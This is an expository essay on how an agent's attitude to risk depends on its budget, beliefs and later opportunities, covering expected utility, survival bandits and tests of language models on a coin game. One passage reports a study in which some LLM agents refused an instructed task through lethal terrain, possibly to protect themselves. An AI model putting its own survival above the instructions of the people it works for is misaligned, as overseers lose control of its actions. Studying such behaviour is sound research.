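# How an agent's attitude to risk can depend on its beliefs as well as its resources

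## What it means for an attitude to risk to depend on beliefs

An attitude to risk is a disposition to accept or refuse gambles. Economists usually treat it as a trait of the agent (a person, a firm, an animal or a computer program), though sometimes as one that changes with the agent's wealth. An agent that learns may refuse a bet on Monday and accept the same bet on Tuesday, with the same amount of money, because it has found something out in between. If it learned something about the bet itself, it has only revised the odds, and its attitude to risk has not changed. But it may also treat the bet differently after learning about something else, such as a future opportunity. Distinguishing these cases requires some formal tools, most of them standard in economics.

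### Expected utility and curvature

In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and collects $1 if that happens on the first toss, $2 on the second, $4 on the third, and so on. Each possible toss adds 50 cents to the average payout, so the average is infinite, yet few people would pay more than a moderate sum to play. The chapter *Choice Under Uncertainty* gives an average of $500,000 even when the game is capped at a million tosses, still far more than a typical player would offer. Gabriel Cramer and Daniel Bernoulli independently proposed the solution that became expected utility theory. They argued that a gain of $2,000 need not be worth twice as much as a gain of $1,000.

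In modern terms, a utility function u assigns a number to each budget b, the amount of resources the agent might end up with. The agent picks the gamble with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities, so the shape of u determines its attitude to risk. Suppose u(b) = √b and a fair coin leaves the agent with either 100 or nothing. The expected utility is ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, which is also the utility of 25 for certain. The agent would therefore swap the gamble for any sure sum above 25, even though the gamble averages 50. A concave curve, which bends downward, produces this risk aversion. A straight line produces risk neutrality, and a curve that bends upward produces a taste for risk.

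The Arrow–Pratt coefficient, which bears the names of the economists Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt, measures the bend:

A(b) = −u″(b) / u′(b)

The coefficient A(b) = −u″(b)/u′(b) measures an agent's aversion to risk at budget b. Multiplying every utility by ten multiplies u″ by ten without changing any choice, and dividing by the slope u′ cancels that factor. An agent would pay roughly ½ × A(b) × σ² to avoid a small gamble with mean zero and variance σ². If u(b) = √b, then A(b) = 1/(2b), so the agent becomes less averse to risk as its budget grows.

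Many models let an agent's attitude to risk change with its resources and go no further. *Risk Awareness in HTN Planning* (Alnazer, Georgievski and Aiello, 2022), a paper on automated planning, separates static risk attitudes from dynamic ones, which change with factors such as wealth. It uses an example from the quiz show "Who Wants to Be a Millionaire". A contestant at the last question can leave with $500,000 or guess, with an even chance of $1,000,000 or $32,000. The guess is worth $516,000 on average. Someone of ordinary means would probably still take the $500,000, while someone already very rich might as well guess. "One-switch" utility functions capture this pattern, because under them the preference between any two gambles reverses at most once as wealth rises. An example is u(b) = b − k·e^(−cb), with k and c positive, whose Arrow–Pratt coefficient of risk aversion falls towards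 zero as wealth b grows.

In a model of this kind the single function A(b) covers everything. Evidence can affect the attitude, but only by way of the gains and losses that follow from acting on it. Two agents with the same utility function and the same budget must treat a given coin alike, whatever each of them has learned. (Alnazer and colleagues do list an agent's history of decisions among the things that can move a dynamic attitude, which comes closer to learning, but their quiz-show example runs through wealth.)

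### Adding what the agent believes

An agent that learns carries a second quantity from one decision to the next, namely the probabilities it assigns to hypotheses about the world. Bayes' rule governs how they change. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of hypothesis H before the evidence. The updated probabilities of all the hypotheses form the posterior, π. Averaging the chance of success over the posterior gives the predictive probability, which is the chance the agent assigns to the next attempt succeeding.

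Now let the agent face several choices in a row, over a horizon of n rounds. What a budget is worth then depends on what the agent can still do with it, and that depends on π. The value function V(b, π) is the best expected result the agent can reach from budget b and posterior π. The calculation runs backwards. With no rounds left, V is simply the basic utility u(b). With n rounds left,

V<sub>n</sub>(b, π) = max over actions of E[ V<sub>n−1</sub>(b′, π′) ]

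where b′ is the budget after the action's outcome, and π′ is the posterior that Bayes' rule yields once the agent has seen that outcome.

The derived risk attitude is the curvature of V in b with π held fixed, and it can differ from the curvature of u. An agent whose basic utility is linear may have a value function with many bends, because some budgets make opportunities available and others rule them out. In *Expected Utility Theory*, Hertzler (1995) similarly derived risk preferences over wealth from decisions about consumption and investment instead of assuming a utility function of wealth.

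A side bet brings the derived attitude into view. Offer the agent a coin on which it wins one unit with probability q and otherwise loses one. Three conditions matter. The agent must know q, or else its answer may reflect its estimate of q. The coin must have nothing to do with the hypotheses in π, so that the toss teaches nothing and hedges nothing. And the coin must land before the agent's next decision, so that the agent can act on the result. The agent accepts when q·V(b+1, π) + (1−q)·V(b−1, π) exceeds V(b, π), which means when q is above the threshold

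q* = [V(b, π) − V(b−1, π)] / [V(b+1, π) − V(b−1, π)]

An agent with a threshold of ½ is risk-neutral. With a lower threshold it accepts some bets that lose on average, and with a higher one it turns down some that win on average.

### A project and a coin

An invented example shows the effect. A risk-neutral agent, with u(b) = b, will later have one chance to stake 2 units on a project that pays 5 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The project is either good, with a success rate of 0.8, or bad, with a success rate of 0.2. The agent's prior probability that the project is good is ⅓. It cannot borrow and has no other opportunities.

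The predictive probability of success is ⅓ × 0.8 + ⅔ × 0.2 = 0.4, so the project returns 0.4 × 5 = 2 on average. This equals its stake, so its expected surplus is zero. The value of any budget is then the budget itself, V(b, π) = b, and the agent requires at least even odds on the coin whether it holds 1 unit or 2.

Next the agent watches one free trial of the project, and the trial succeeds. Bayes' rule raises the probability of a good project to (⅓ × 0.8) / 0.4 = ⅔. The predictive probability of success rises to ⅔ × 0.8 + ⅓ × 0.2 = 0.6, so the project now has an expected return of 3 on a stake of 2, a surplus of 1. The agent's budget and the coin are unchanged, but the value function now includes this surplus at every budget of 2 or more, and not at smaller budgets.

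For a surplus s of zero or more, V(0) = 0, V(1) = 1, V(2) = 2 + s and V(3) = 3 + s. With 1 unit in hand, the coin leads either to 2 units, worth 2 + s, or to nothing. The agent accepts when q(2 + s) > 1:

q > 1 / (2 + s)

With 2 units, a win leads to 3 units, worth 3 + s, and a loss to a single unit that cannot buy into the project. The agent accepts when q(3 + s) + (1 − q) > 2 + s:

q > (1 + s) / (2 + s)

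At s = 1 the thresholds are ⅓ and ⅔. With 1 unit, the agent will accept a coin bet that wins only 40% of the time, at an average loss of 0.2 units, because it can enter the project only by winning. With 2 units, it will refuse a coin bet that wins 60% of the time, at an average gain of 0.2 units, because a loss would keep it out of the project. The second difference V(b+1) − 2V(b) + V(b−1), the counterpart of the second derivative for whole-unit budgets, equals +s at a budget of 1 and −s at a budget of 2. The same good news therefore bends the value function upward at one budget and downward at the next, so optimism does not always make an agent bolder.

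| What the agent knows about the project | Threshold with 1 unit | Threshold with 2 units | Threshold with 3 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior only (s = 0) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| One failure (s = −2/3, so it declines) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| One success (s = 1) | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Two successes (s = 5/3) | 3/11 | 8/11 | 1/2 |
| Certain that it is good (s = 2) | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |

A failed trial doesn't change the thresholds, since an agent can always decline a bad project and the surplus it can count on never drops below zero. An agent with 3 units stays risk-neutral throughout because it has enough units for the project whether it wins or loses the toss.

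Beliefs reach the attitude in this example only through the agent's inability to borrow. If it could borrow freely at no cost, it could take the project from any budget, V would be b + s everywhere, and the threshold would be ½ after any evidence. More generally, if the value function has the form

V(b, π) = α(π) + β(π) × g(b)

with β positive, then π drops out of the Arrow–Pratt coefficient of V. Learning may make such an agent far better off without changing its attitude to a side bet at all. For beliefs to matter, good news has to raise the value of some budgets by more than this formula allows.

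*Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (2009) gives a related result for an agent that makes one decision now and another after learning something. Suppose the agent's total utility is the sum of two parts, one for each decision, and both parts depend on the unknown state of the world. Suppose also that the first decision does not affect which options are available later. Then the best first decision does not depend on how much information the agent expects to receive. The coin toss violates the second condition, because losing it can leave the agent unable to undertake the project.

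It seems better to accept a derived attitude to risk as real, since it determines which bets the agent takes, and to keep it separate from the basic utility u. Someone could object that the agent's tastes have not changed, and that a risk-neutral agent which calculates well has not changed its attitude to anything. That is true of u, but most talk of risk attitudes, in economics and outside it, concerns gambles over money, which nobody consumes. On Hertzler's approach, even an ordinary saver's aversion to losing wealth derives from what the saver expects to do with it. If derived attitudes do not count, then neither does a large part of what people call risk aversion.

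### Other reasons for a changed choice

The odds effect is the most common source of confusion. Before the trial, the agent with 2 units was indifferent to the project, and afterwards it is keen. Its attitude in that choice has not changed. It is keen because the predictive probability rose from 0.4 to 0.6, and a risk-neutral agent takes any gamble whose average return exceeds its stake. An observer who saw only that the agent now stakes its 2 units might wrongly describe it as bolder. Its derived attitude with 2 units has in fact moved towards caution, and it is less ready to take the coin than it was before the trial.

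The value of information is a separate matter again. Go back to the prior, and suppose the agent knows that it will see one free trial before it must decide. With probability 0.4 the trial succeeds and the surplus becomes 1. With probability 0.6 it fails, and the agent declines and loses nothing. The project, worthless a moment ago, is now worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4 to anyone who can afford it. An agent with 3 units would pay up to 0.4 for the trial. With a large enough budget it would also accept a small losing gamble on the project itself, if the outcome taught it as much as the trial would. That looks like a taste for risk and is really a purchase of evidence. (An agent with exactly 2 units would pay nothing, since any fee would leave it short of the stake.)

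An unrelated coin supplies no evidence, so this motive can affect the side bet only indirectly. With the trial still to come, the surplus in the formulas is 0.4, and the thresholds for 1 and 2 units become 5/12 and 7/12. The prospect of learning has therefore changed the agent's attitude to risk before it has learned anything. This is also why V needs the whole posterior and not just the predictive probability. An agent that is certain the success rate is exactly 0.4 assigns the same chance to the next success, but it can learn nothing from a trial, so the project stays worthless and both thresholds stay at ½.

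Evidence of this sort rarely settles a question. Here, the project is still bad with probability ⅓ after a successful trial. In *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, Epstein (1980) judged that the common two-period analyses, in which an agent acts under uncertainty and then learns the true state with certainty, were inadequate.

The remaining possibility is that beliefs enter the basic utility itself. With beliefs-dependent utility, the modeller writes u(b, π) and assumes that risk aversion varies with π. One example is u(b, π) = −e^(−a·b), where a depends on the posterior. The agent then accepts the one-unit coin when q exceeds e^a / (1 + e^a). If good news lowers a from 0.5 to 0.2, the threshold falls from about 0.62 to about 0.55. The shift is the same at every budget and would occur even if the agent had no project. This suggests that a beliefs-dependent attitude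 could in principle be distinguished from a derived one by removing every later opportunity and offering the coin again. The agent's attitude to risk would still vary with its beliefs if its utility depended on them, but a derived attitude would revert to the one given by the basic utility. Economists have published models with this kind of utility, mostly to explain how investors behave.

### Preferences induced by a later decision

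The theory behind derived attitudes goes back to work on saving, where the later decision is how much to consume. Suppose a person will have a lifetime wealth of either 32 or 8, with equal probability, to spend over two periods. Her utility is √c₁ + √c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are her consumption in each period, and savings earn no interest. If she learns her wealth before the first period, she splits it evenly, which gives a utility of 8 or 4 and an average of 6. A certain wealth of 18 would give her the same utility. If she learns her wealth only after the first period, she has to choose c₁ without knowing it. Her best choice is about 5.6, which gives an expected utility of 5.71, equivalent to a certain wealth of only 16.3. The lottery averages 20 in both cases, so the discount for risk grows from 2 to 3.7 solely because she learns her wealth after choosing c₁ rather than before.

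Mossin (1969), in *A Note on Uncertainty and Preferences in a Temporal Context*, examined preferences under temporal uncertainty. Spence and Zeckhauser (1972), in *The Effect of the Timing of Consumption Decisions*, examined how the timing of consumption decisions and of a lottery's resolution affects which lottery a person picks. The abstract of *The Cost of Delayed Lottery Resolution* (1988) summarizes the earlier literature's conclusion that if someone must make consumption decisions while waiting for a lottery to resolve, the lottery's utility will not equal its expected utility. So a utility function of wealth, with its Arrow–Pratt coefficient, may give the wrong value for a gamble that resolves late.

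In *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, David Kreps and Evan Porteus (1978) gave axioms for an agent that cares when uncertainty resolves, and showed that no single utility function over payoffs can represent its choices. In their model, this concern with timing may be a basic taste, present even when early news has no practical use. In *Dynamic Choice Theory and Dynamic Programming*, Kreps and Porteus (1979) extended the theory to strategies in sequential problems and showed how to define value functions for an agent with such preferences.

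Their other 1979 paper, *Temporal von Neumann-Morgenstern Induced Preferences*, studies preferences over income that come from preferences over consumption. These induced preferences typically have no expected-utility form, and they can depart from it in two ways. First, the agent prefers uncertainty to be resolved earlier because that helps with planning. Second, the preferences may violate the substitution axiom even among lotteries that all resolve on the same date. (Under that axiom, an agent that is indifferent between two prospects is also indifferent between them and any lottery over them.) The 1978 preferences can accommodate the first departure but not the second, and Kreps and Porteus worked out the exact conditions under which those preferences suffice.

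An example adapted from Ergin and Sarver (2015), *Hidden actions and preferences for timing of resolution of uncertainty*, shows the second departure. A student is waiting to hear which of two schools she will attend, and must also buy a house. Suppose, for illustration, that either school is worth 10 to her with a house nearby and 4 with a house across town. If she knows which school she will attend, she can buy nearby and get 10. If the schools are equally likely and she must buy before she hears, her expected value is only 7, because half the time the house will be across town from her school. She is therefore indifferent between the schools but prefers a certain place at either one to a coin toss between them, a combination that the substitution axiom rules out.

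Machina (1984), in *Temporal risk and the nature of induced preferences*, dealt with the more general class to which this case belongs. In Ergin and Sarver's notation, slightly simplified, the value of a lottery p is

W(p) = max over θ of [ U(p; θ) − c(θ) ]

where θ is the action the agent takes while it waits, c(θ) is the cost of that action and U(p; θ) is the expected utility of the lottery given the action. For any one action, U is a straight-line function of the probabilities in p. The maximum of several straight lines is a curve that bends upward. Hence a mixture of two lotteries is never worth more than the average of the two, and is worth less whenever they call for different preparations. The Kreps–Porteus case adds the restriction U(p; θ) = f(p) × g(θ), under which the action changes how much the lottery matters but not how it ranks against others. The student's house does change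 the ranking, so her preferences fall outside it.

These results limit when the definition of the derived risk attitude applies. If a coin lands before the next decision, the agent maximises the expected value of V(b′, π). V then acts as a utility function, and its curvature has the usual meaning. If the coin lands later, the curvature need not have that meaning. For example, the agent with 1 unit that has seen the project succeed accepts any win chance above ⅓ if the toss comes before the project's deadline, but the threshold returns to ½ if the toss comes after it, because a win would then arrive too late to be of use.

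Theorists have not agreed on how to handle this. Kraus and Sagi (1999), in *Inter-Temporal Preference for Flexibility and Risky Choice*, offered a theory of changing tastes as one way to resolve the problem that Kreps and Porteus had raised twenty years earlier. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026) examined three properties that standard dynamic models cannot combine: consistency over time, a separation of risk preferences from time preferences, and indifference to when risk resolves. They found conditions under which all three hold in a problem of consumption and portfolio choice. They also found that quantitatively reasonable departures from those conditions can cause surprisingly little inconsistency. These results do not settle how much the late resolution of risk can change the price of a gamble.

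Ergin and Sarver also pointed out that a person who seems to want early news for its own sake may be taking some action that the economist does not see, such as choosing a house or preparing mentally for a disappointment. Similarly, someone who watched the bets of the agent with the coin but knew nothing of its project would see that, with 1 unit, it had gone from demanding even odds to accepting one chance in three. They would naturally conclude that it had acquired a taste for gambling.

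## A game that ends at ruin, with known odds

An agent's attitude to risk can change a great deal without any learning. A gambler with a few coins left and many rounds to play has reason to be careful, because going broke would mean missing all of those rounds. In the last round, the same gambler may as well try for a big win. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) models this situation for an agent that knows every probability from the start. Only its budget and the number of remaining rounds can change its choices, so the model is a useful baseline for the cases with learning.

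### The model

The model is a version of the "survival bandit". In a bandit problem, which takes its name from slot machines, an agent repeatedly picks from a fixed set of actions, each of which pays a random reward. In the survival version the rewards go into or come out of a budget, and play stops for good when the budget reaches zero. An outcome with reward R moves the budget from b to

b′ = b + max(−b, R)

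The maximum keeps the budget from going below zero. If an agent with 1 unit faces a loss of 10, it loses only that unit, and the other 9 fall on someone else or on no one. This is limited liability, the position of a shareholder whose company goes bankrupt owing more than it owns. The clipped reward, max(−b, R), is the part of the gain or loss that reaches the agent.

The agent's instructions are to maximise the expected sum of clipped rewards over T rounds. They contain no curved utility function, no penalty for variance and no separate wish to survive, so the stated objective is risk-neutral throughout. Since the clipped rewards add up to the change in the budget, maximising them is the same as maximising the expected final budget. In the notation of the previous section, u(b) = b, and the posterior drops out because there is nothing to learn. Let v<sub>n</sub>(b) be the best expected gain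 with n rounds left, so that V<sub>n</sub>(b) = b + v<sub>n</sub>(b). An action a is then worth

E[max(−b, R<sub>a</sub>)] + Σ P(b′ | b, a) × v<sub>n−1</sub>(b′)

where the sum runs over positive budgets b′ only, because a ruined agent earns nothing more. Jarne Ornia and colleagues call the two parts "limited liability" and "survival". The limited-liability term favours risk, since it counts gains in full and losses only up to the budget. The survival term favours caution, since every chance of ruin removes some of the future from the sum.

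### The coin game

In one of the paper's examples, an agent chooses between two coins. The silver coin pays 1 unit for certain, and the gold coin either pays 10 units or costs 10, with equal probability. The gold coin's average payoff is zero, so a risk-neutral agent with unlimited funds would always choose silver.

Backward induction solves the game by starting from the last round. In that round, silver turns a budget of b into b + 1. For budgets up to 10, gold leads to b + 10 or to nothing, an average of b/2 + 5. Gold is therefore better below 8 units and silver above, with a tie at 8. An agent with 1 unit expects 5.5 from gold and 2 from silver.

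One step back, with two rounds left, we need to consider only two budgets. With 2 units, silver leads to 3 units, which are worth 6.5 in the last round. Gold leads to 12 units, worth 13, half the time and to ruin otherwise, so it also averages 6.5. With 11 units, silver leads to 12 units, worth 13. Gold is equally likely to lead to 21 units, worth 22, or to 1 unit, worth 5.5, for an average of 13.75.

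So an agent that starts a three-round game with 1 unit should gamble, because it can expect a final budget of ½ × 13.75 = 6.875 if it begins with gold and 6.5 if it begins with silver. Subtracting the unit it already holds leaves its expected gain, which the model splits into immediate and later gains. Gold brings an expected 4.5 at once and 1.375 later, while silver brings 1 at once and 4.5 later. In a ten-round game the immediate gains are the same, but the later gains rise to 4.5 for gold and 9 for silver. Silver is then the better start, with a total expected gain of 10 compared with 9 for gold.

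The same calculation for every horizon up to ten gives these expected final budgets for an agent with 1 unit:

| Rounds | Gold first | Silver first | Better start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 2 | Gold |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | Tie |
| 3 | 6.875 | 6.5 | Gold |
| 4 | 7.25 | 7.25 | Tie |
| 5 | 7.72 | 7.63 | Gold |
| 6 | 8.06 | 8.06 | Tie |
| 7 | 8.5 | 8.5 | Tie |
| 8 | 9 | 9 | Tie |
| 9 | 9.5 | 10 | Silver |
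| 10 | 10 | 11 | Silver |

In most of the ties, the agent does better by gambling and is indifferent only about when. If it plans one gold toss and otherwise plays silver, it ends with T + 10 units half the time and nothing the other half, whichever round it picks for the toss (provided its budget is still 10 or less at that point). The average, (T + 10)/2, is more than the T + 1 units from silver alone whenever T is below 8. So in a two-round game the agent should gamble, but it may play silver first.

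At three rounds, the agent strictly prefers gold because, if it wins the first toss, it can toss the gold coin again at 11 units. If it instead played silver twice after a win, a gold start would average only 6.5, the same as a silver start. The second gold toss raises that average by 0.375. The cap does not reduce the loss on this toss, since the agent can pay 10 in full. But a loss would leave 1 unit with one round to go, and the cap makes that position worth 5.5, which is enough to make the toss worthwhile. The survival term favours risk here because it includes all the limited liability of later rounds. The distinction between the two terms is therefore a good guide but not a strict rule.

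A long game doesn't rule out gambling either. By the same calculation, an agent that starts a twelve-round game with 1 unit should play silver ten times, reach 11 units, and then toss the gold coin. The choice depends on how many rounds remain, and even in a long game that number eventually becomes small.

### What "risk-seeking" means here

Jarne Ornia and colleagues define three kinds of choice. A choice is risk-neutral if it has the highest expected reward before clipping. It follows survival preferences if it has the highest probability of survival, over one round or the whole game. It is risk-seeking if it has the highest expected reward when losses count as zero. One choice can meet several definitions, as silver does when it has both the higher average and the lower risk.

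The paper notes that these terms do not exactly match the usual ones, which depend on the curvature of a utility function. The difference is large. Suppose an agent with 1 unit and one round left is offered the side bet from the previous section, a one-unit bet on an unrelated coin that is settled before the last round. Budgets of 0, 1 and 2 are worth 0, 5.5 and 6 at that point, so the agent should accept only if its chance of winning exceeds 5.5/6, or about 92%. The agent is extremely risk-averse as measured by the curvature of its value function, but it will choose the gold coin in the last round, which counts as risk-seeking in the paper's sense.

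Both choices make sense together. The gold coin offers an even chance of 10 units for a stake of 1, and losing the side bet would deprive the agent of that bargain, just as a lost toss could deprive it of the project in the previous section. With 8 units, the agent accepts a side bet with any chance of winning above one third, because budgets of 7, 8 and 9 are worth 8.5, 9 and 10. This is a taste for risk in the ordinary sense, and it comes from the kink where the best last move switches from gold to silver.

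The last-round gamble looks "risk-seeking", in the paper's sense, to an outsider who counts the whole loss of 10, but the agent needs no taste for risk to take it because it counts only its own share of that loss.

### The general results

The paper's theorems give conditions under which each kind of choice is optimal in any game of this type. Lemma 1 shows that, for any number of remaining rounds, there is a budget above which the agent picks the action with the highest expected reward. The proof works backwards from the last round. Rewards have a limit, so an agent that can cover the worst loss in the last round gets no benefit from the cap, and its expected gain no longer depends on its budget. One round earlier, if the agent can cover two such losses, its choice cannot affect its expected gain in the last round, so it again picks the action with the highest expected reward. The same argument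 applies to each earlier round. Thirty units are certainly enough in a three-round coin game.

Theorem 1 concerns short-term caution. Suppose one action is always at least as likely as any other to get the agent through the next round. Let δ be its smallest advantage in survival probability over the other actions at budgets up to some limit, and let ε be the largest amount by which another action's expected clipped reward exceeds its own at those budgets. Let v<sub>max</sub> and v<sub>min</sub> be the highest and lowest values of the remaining rounds, across the possible budgets. The agent picks the safe action if

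δ ≥ (ε + v<sub>max</sub> − v<sub>min</sub>) / v<sub>max</sub>

The proof assumes that the safe action, if the agent survives, leads to the worst possible budget, while any other action leads to the best. If the safe action is still better under these assumptions, it must also be better in the actual game. Jarne Ornia and colleagues argue that the condition will eventually hold as the horizon grows, because v<sub>max</sub> grows with every added round, while the gap between v<sub>max</sub> and v<sub>min</sub> need not.

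The proof implies that the minimum is taken over a set of budgets that excludes zero, because it treats the probabilities of all the next budgets in the set as adding up to the probability of survival. But the preprint defines the set as all budgets the agent could have, which includes zero because the agent can be ruined. A budget of zero has no future value, so under that definition v<sub>min</sub> would be 0 and the right-hand side of the condition would be 1 + ε/v<sub>max</sub>. δ cannot exceed 1 because it is a difference between two probabilities, so the condition would fail whenever a riskier action offered any immediate advantage, which is the only case where the theorem is of interest.

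On that reading, the theorem fits the coin game well. At budgets up to 10, silver's advantage in survival is ½. Gold's advantage in immediate clipped reward is greatest at 1 unit, where it is 4.5 − 1 = 3.5. In the first round of ten, the nine remaining rounds are worth between 9 and 9.75 across the positive whole-number budgets. The right-hand side is therefore (3.5 + 0.75)/9.75, or about 0.44, which is below ½, so the condition holds. If a budget of zero were included, the right-hand side would be about 1.36, which no δ could reach. The condition first holds at nine rounds, which is also where the table switches to silver.

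Theorem 2 extends the argument to survival until the end of the game. If the agent goes broke at any point, its total loss is the budget b it holds now, whatever it won in between. An action is therefore worth P × G − (1 − P) × b, where P is the probability of lasting to the end and G is the average gain if the agent does. The safer action is better when its advantage in P, multiplied by b, is at least as large as the other action's advantage in P × G. In the three-round game, a silver start lasts to the end 50% of the time and a gold start 37.5% of the time, while P × G is 6 for silver and 6.5 for gold. With a budget of 1, silver's survival advantage is worth 0.125, which is less than gold's advantage of 0.5 in P × G, so gold is the better start. The theorem does little more than break down the expected value, because P and G already depend on the best plan for the later rounds.

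Theorem 3 deals with gambling at small budgets. Write R⁺(a) for the expected reward of action a counting only its non-negative outcomes, and P⁺(a) for the probability of those outcomes. Let ā be the action with the highest R⁺. For budgets so small that any loss would mean ruin, the agent prefers ā to another action a if

R⁺(ā) − R⁺(a) ≥ v<sub>max</sub> × P⁺(a) − v<sub>min</sub> × P⁺(ā) + b

In the proof, such an agent loses only b whenever it loses, so the comparison depends only on the possible gains and the chances of continuing to play. In the last round the agent can't continue, so both v terms vanish and the condition is easy to meet with a small budget.

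The condition is sufficient but far from necessary. In the last round of the coin game, R⁺ is 5 for gold and 1 for silver, so the theorem guarantees that gold is better up to a budget of 4, although it is better for any budget below 8. With three rounds left and 1 unit, the left-hand side of the condition is still 4 but the right-hand side is 5, so the theorem doesn't apply, even though gold is the better first choice. Predicting the choice in a particular game usually requires solving the game.

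The paper also solves a randomly generated game with ten actions and whole-number outcomes from −20 to 20. The benchmark was the average reward from repeating the best action every round, with no cap on losses. Agents with low budgets beat it at very short horizons, because their losses were capped, but fell behind it at longer ones, because they had to give up expected reward for safety. The conflict between expected reward and safety also arises without a cap on losses. In the laboratory experiment in *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment*, human subjects withdrew earnings from a fluctuating cash reserve and risked bankruptcy if they withdrew too aggressively. The policy with the highest expected earnings was not necessarily the one with the best odds of survival.

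### Ruin without a deadline

In the coin game, the agent gambles because the game is about to end. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (Chen, 2026) removes the deadline and finds that the direction the budget tends to move can have a similar effect. Chen's agent is also risk-neutral and knows the odds, but it plays until ruin and gives less weight to later rewards. Its losses have no cap, and ruin may carry a separate penalty.

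In one of Chen's growing environments, a safe action adds 1 unit, while a risky one adds 24 with probability 0.65 or loses 30. The risky action gains 5.1 units on average, yet the agent takes the safe action in the 30 states nearest to ruin, growing slowly until it can survive a loss. In a declining environment, the safe action loses 16 units, while the risky one adds 30 with probability 0.4 or loses 50, for an average loss of 18. Here the agent gambles in the 16 states nearest to ruin, where the safe action would ruin it immediately. Chen calls this the "hail Mary" effect and found it in all 69 declining environments tested.

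That result depends heavily on the penalty for ruin. In the declining example the penalty is 100,000, and postponing it by one round reduces its present weight by 5%, which far outweighs a difference of 2 units in average loss. If the penalty were zero, which the model permits, the agent in those 16 states would do better to take the safe action and stop losing. Gambling is therefore optimal in decline only if the agent also has something to gain from delaying ruin.

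Chen compares these patterns with prospect theory, a psychological theory in which people feel losses more keenly than gains and take more risks to avoid losses than to make gains. The comparison uses the ratio of the fall in future value after a loss to the rise after a win. In the growing example, this ratio settles at about 2.23 far from ruin, close to a classic estimate that people weigh losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains. The resemblance is weaker than it looks, because far from ruin both changes in future value shrink towards zero, so the immediate rewards determine the agent's choice and it always takes the risky action. Chen warns that the ratio is not an estimate of the psychological quantity, and does not claim that the mechanism explains human behaviour.

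### A trial with language models

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also tested five language models on the coin game. Three were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The other two were non-reasoning models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The prompt gave the model a budget of $1 and described the two coins and a game of three or ten rounds that would stop if the money ran out. It told the model to act as a rational player who maximises expected returns, and asked for its first choice. One version allowed as much computation as the model needed, and another, for the three-round game, asked for a fast and intuitive answer.

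| Model | 3 rounds, unlimited reasoning | 3 rounds, fast answer | 10 rounds, unlimited reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Gold | Silver | Silver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gold | Silver | Silver |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gold | Silver | Silver |
| GPT-4o | Silver | Not reported | Silver |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Silver | Not reported | Silver |

The reasoning models gave the optimal answer at both horizons when they had time to work it out. The authors took this as a sign that awareness of limited liability emerges with reasoning ability. They said they were not claiming statistical significance, and left a thorough experiment to future work.

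The printed answers support a narrower conclusion. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the three-round game by backward induction, getting 6.875 and 6.5, and o3 reported the same values after rounding. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a careful calculation but showed none. In the ten-round game, Gemini changed its accounting and subtracted the full $10 for a loss, which gave gains of 10 for silver and 4.5 for gold. With the cap, the gains are 10 and 9. Silver was still the right choice, but the same accounting would have led Gemini to choose silver in the three-round game too.

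The prompt leaves room for both methods because it requires a losing player to "pay up" without stating that any unpaid debt is cancelled. A player who expects to owe the remaining $9 should choose silver at any horizon. The fast answers can also be explained without the implicit risk aversion that the paper attributes to limited reasoning. A model that only compares an average of $1 with an average of zero will pick silver even if it isn't risk-averse.

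The trial therefore shows only how a few models answered one puzzle in 2025. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) have since studied the broader question of whether language models' choices under uncertainty follow stable and interpretable patterns, in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*.

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed language-model agents in a simulated world where every step uses energy and an agent dies when it runs out. They told the agents to fetch a treasure, in some trials by a safe path and in others through lethal poison. For GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, compliance fell from 100% to 33% when the path was lethal. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time. The percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests each condition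 had very few trials.

Those agents had no stated reward to maximise, so it is hard to tell whether refusing was a mistake. The ones that entered the poison got only about half as far as on the safe path, presumably because it killed them. An agent that refused may have been protecting itself, or it may have judged that it would never reach the treasure. The coin game avoids this problem because anyone can calculate the best move and compare it with the agent's choice.

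### An agent with nothing to learn

Jarne Ornia and colleagues list several simplifications in their model, including a single resource and a perfectly rational agent. The most important one for an agent's beliefs is that the agent already knows every probability and reward. In the coin game, a lost toss changes only the agent's budget, because the agent was already certain that the gold coin was fair. An agent unsure of the odds would also learn from each toss, and ruin would end both its play and its learning.

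## The same game when the odds must be learned

Suppose the agent in the coin game doesn't know how the gold coin is weighted. If it could never go broke, it would have only its beliefs to keep track of. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) treats a Bayesian who chooses repeatedly between a known safe payoff and a risky option with unknown odds. In that problem the posterior holds all the information that an optimal decision requires. Once ruin is possible, the agent has to track its budget as well. With n rounds left, the best expected final budget in the coin game is the larger of two values:

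silver: V<sub>n−1</sub>(b + 1, π)

gold: p × V<sub>n−1</sub>(b + 10, π⁺) + (1 − p) × V<sub>n−1</sub>(max(b − 10, 0), π⁻)

Here p is the predictive probability that gold wins, π⁺ is the posterior after a win, and π⁻ is the posterior after a loss. A budget of zero is worth zero whatever the agent believes. Choosing silver doesn't change the belief because its result is certain. A win on gold raises both the agent's budget and its estimate of the chance that gold wins, and a loss lowers both.

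### A coin with unknown weighting

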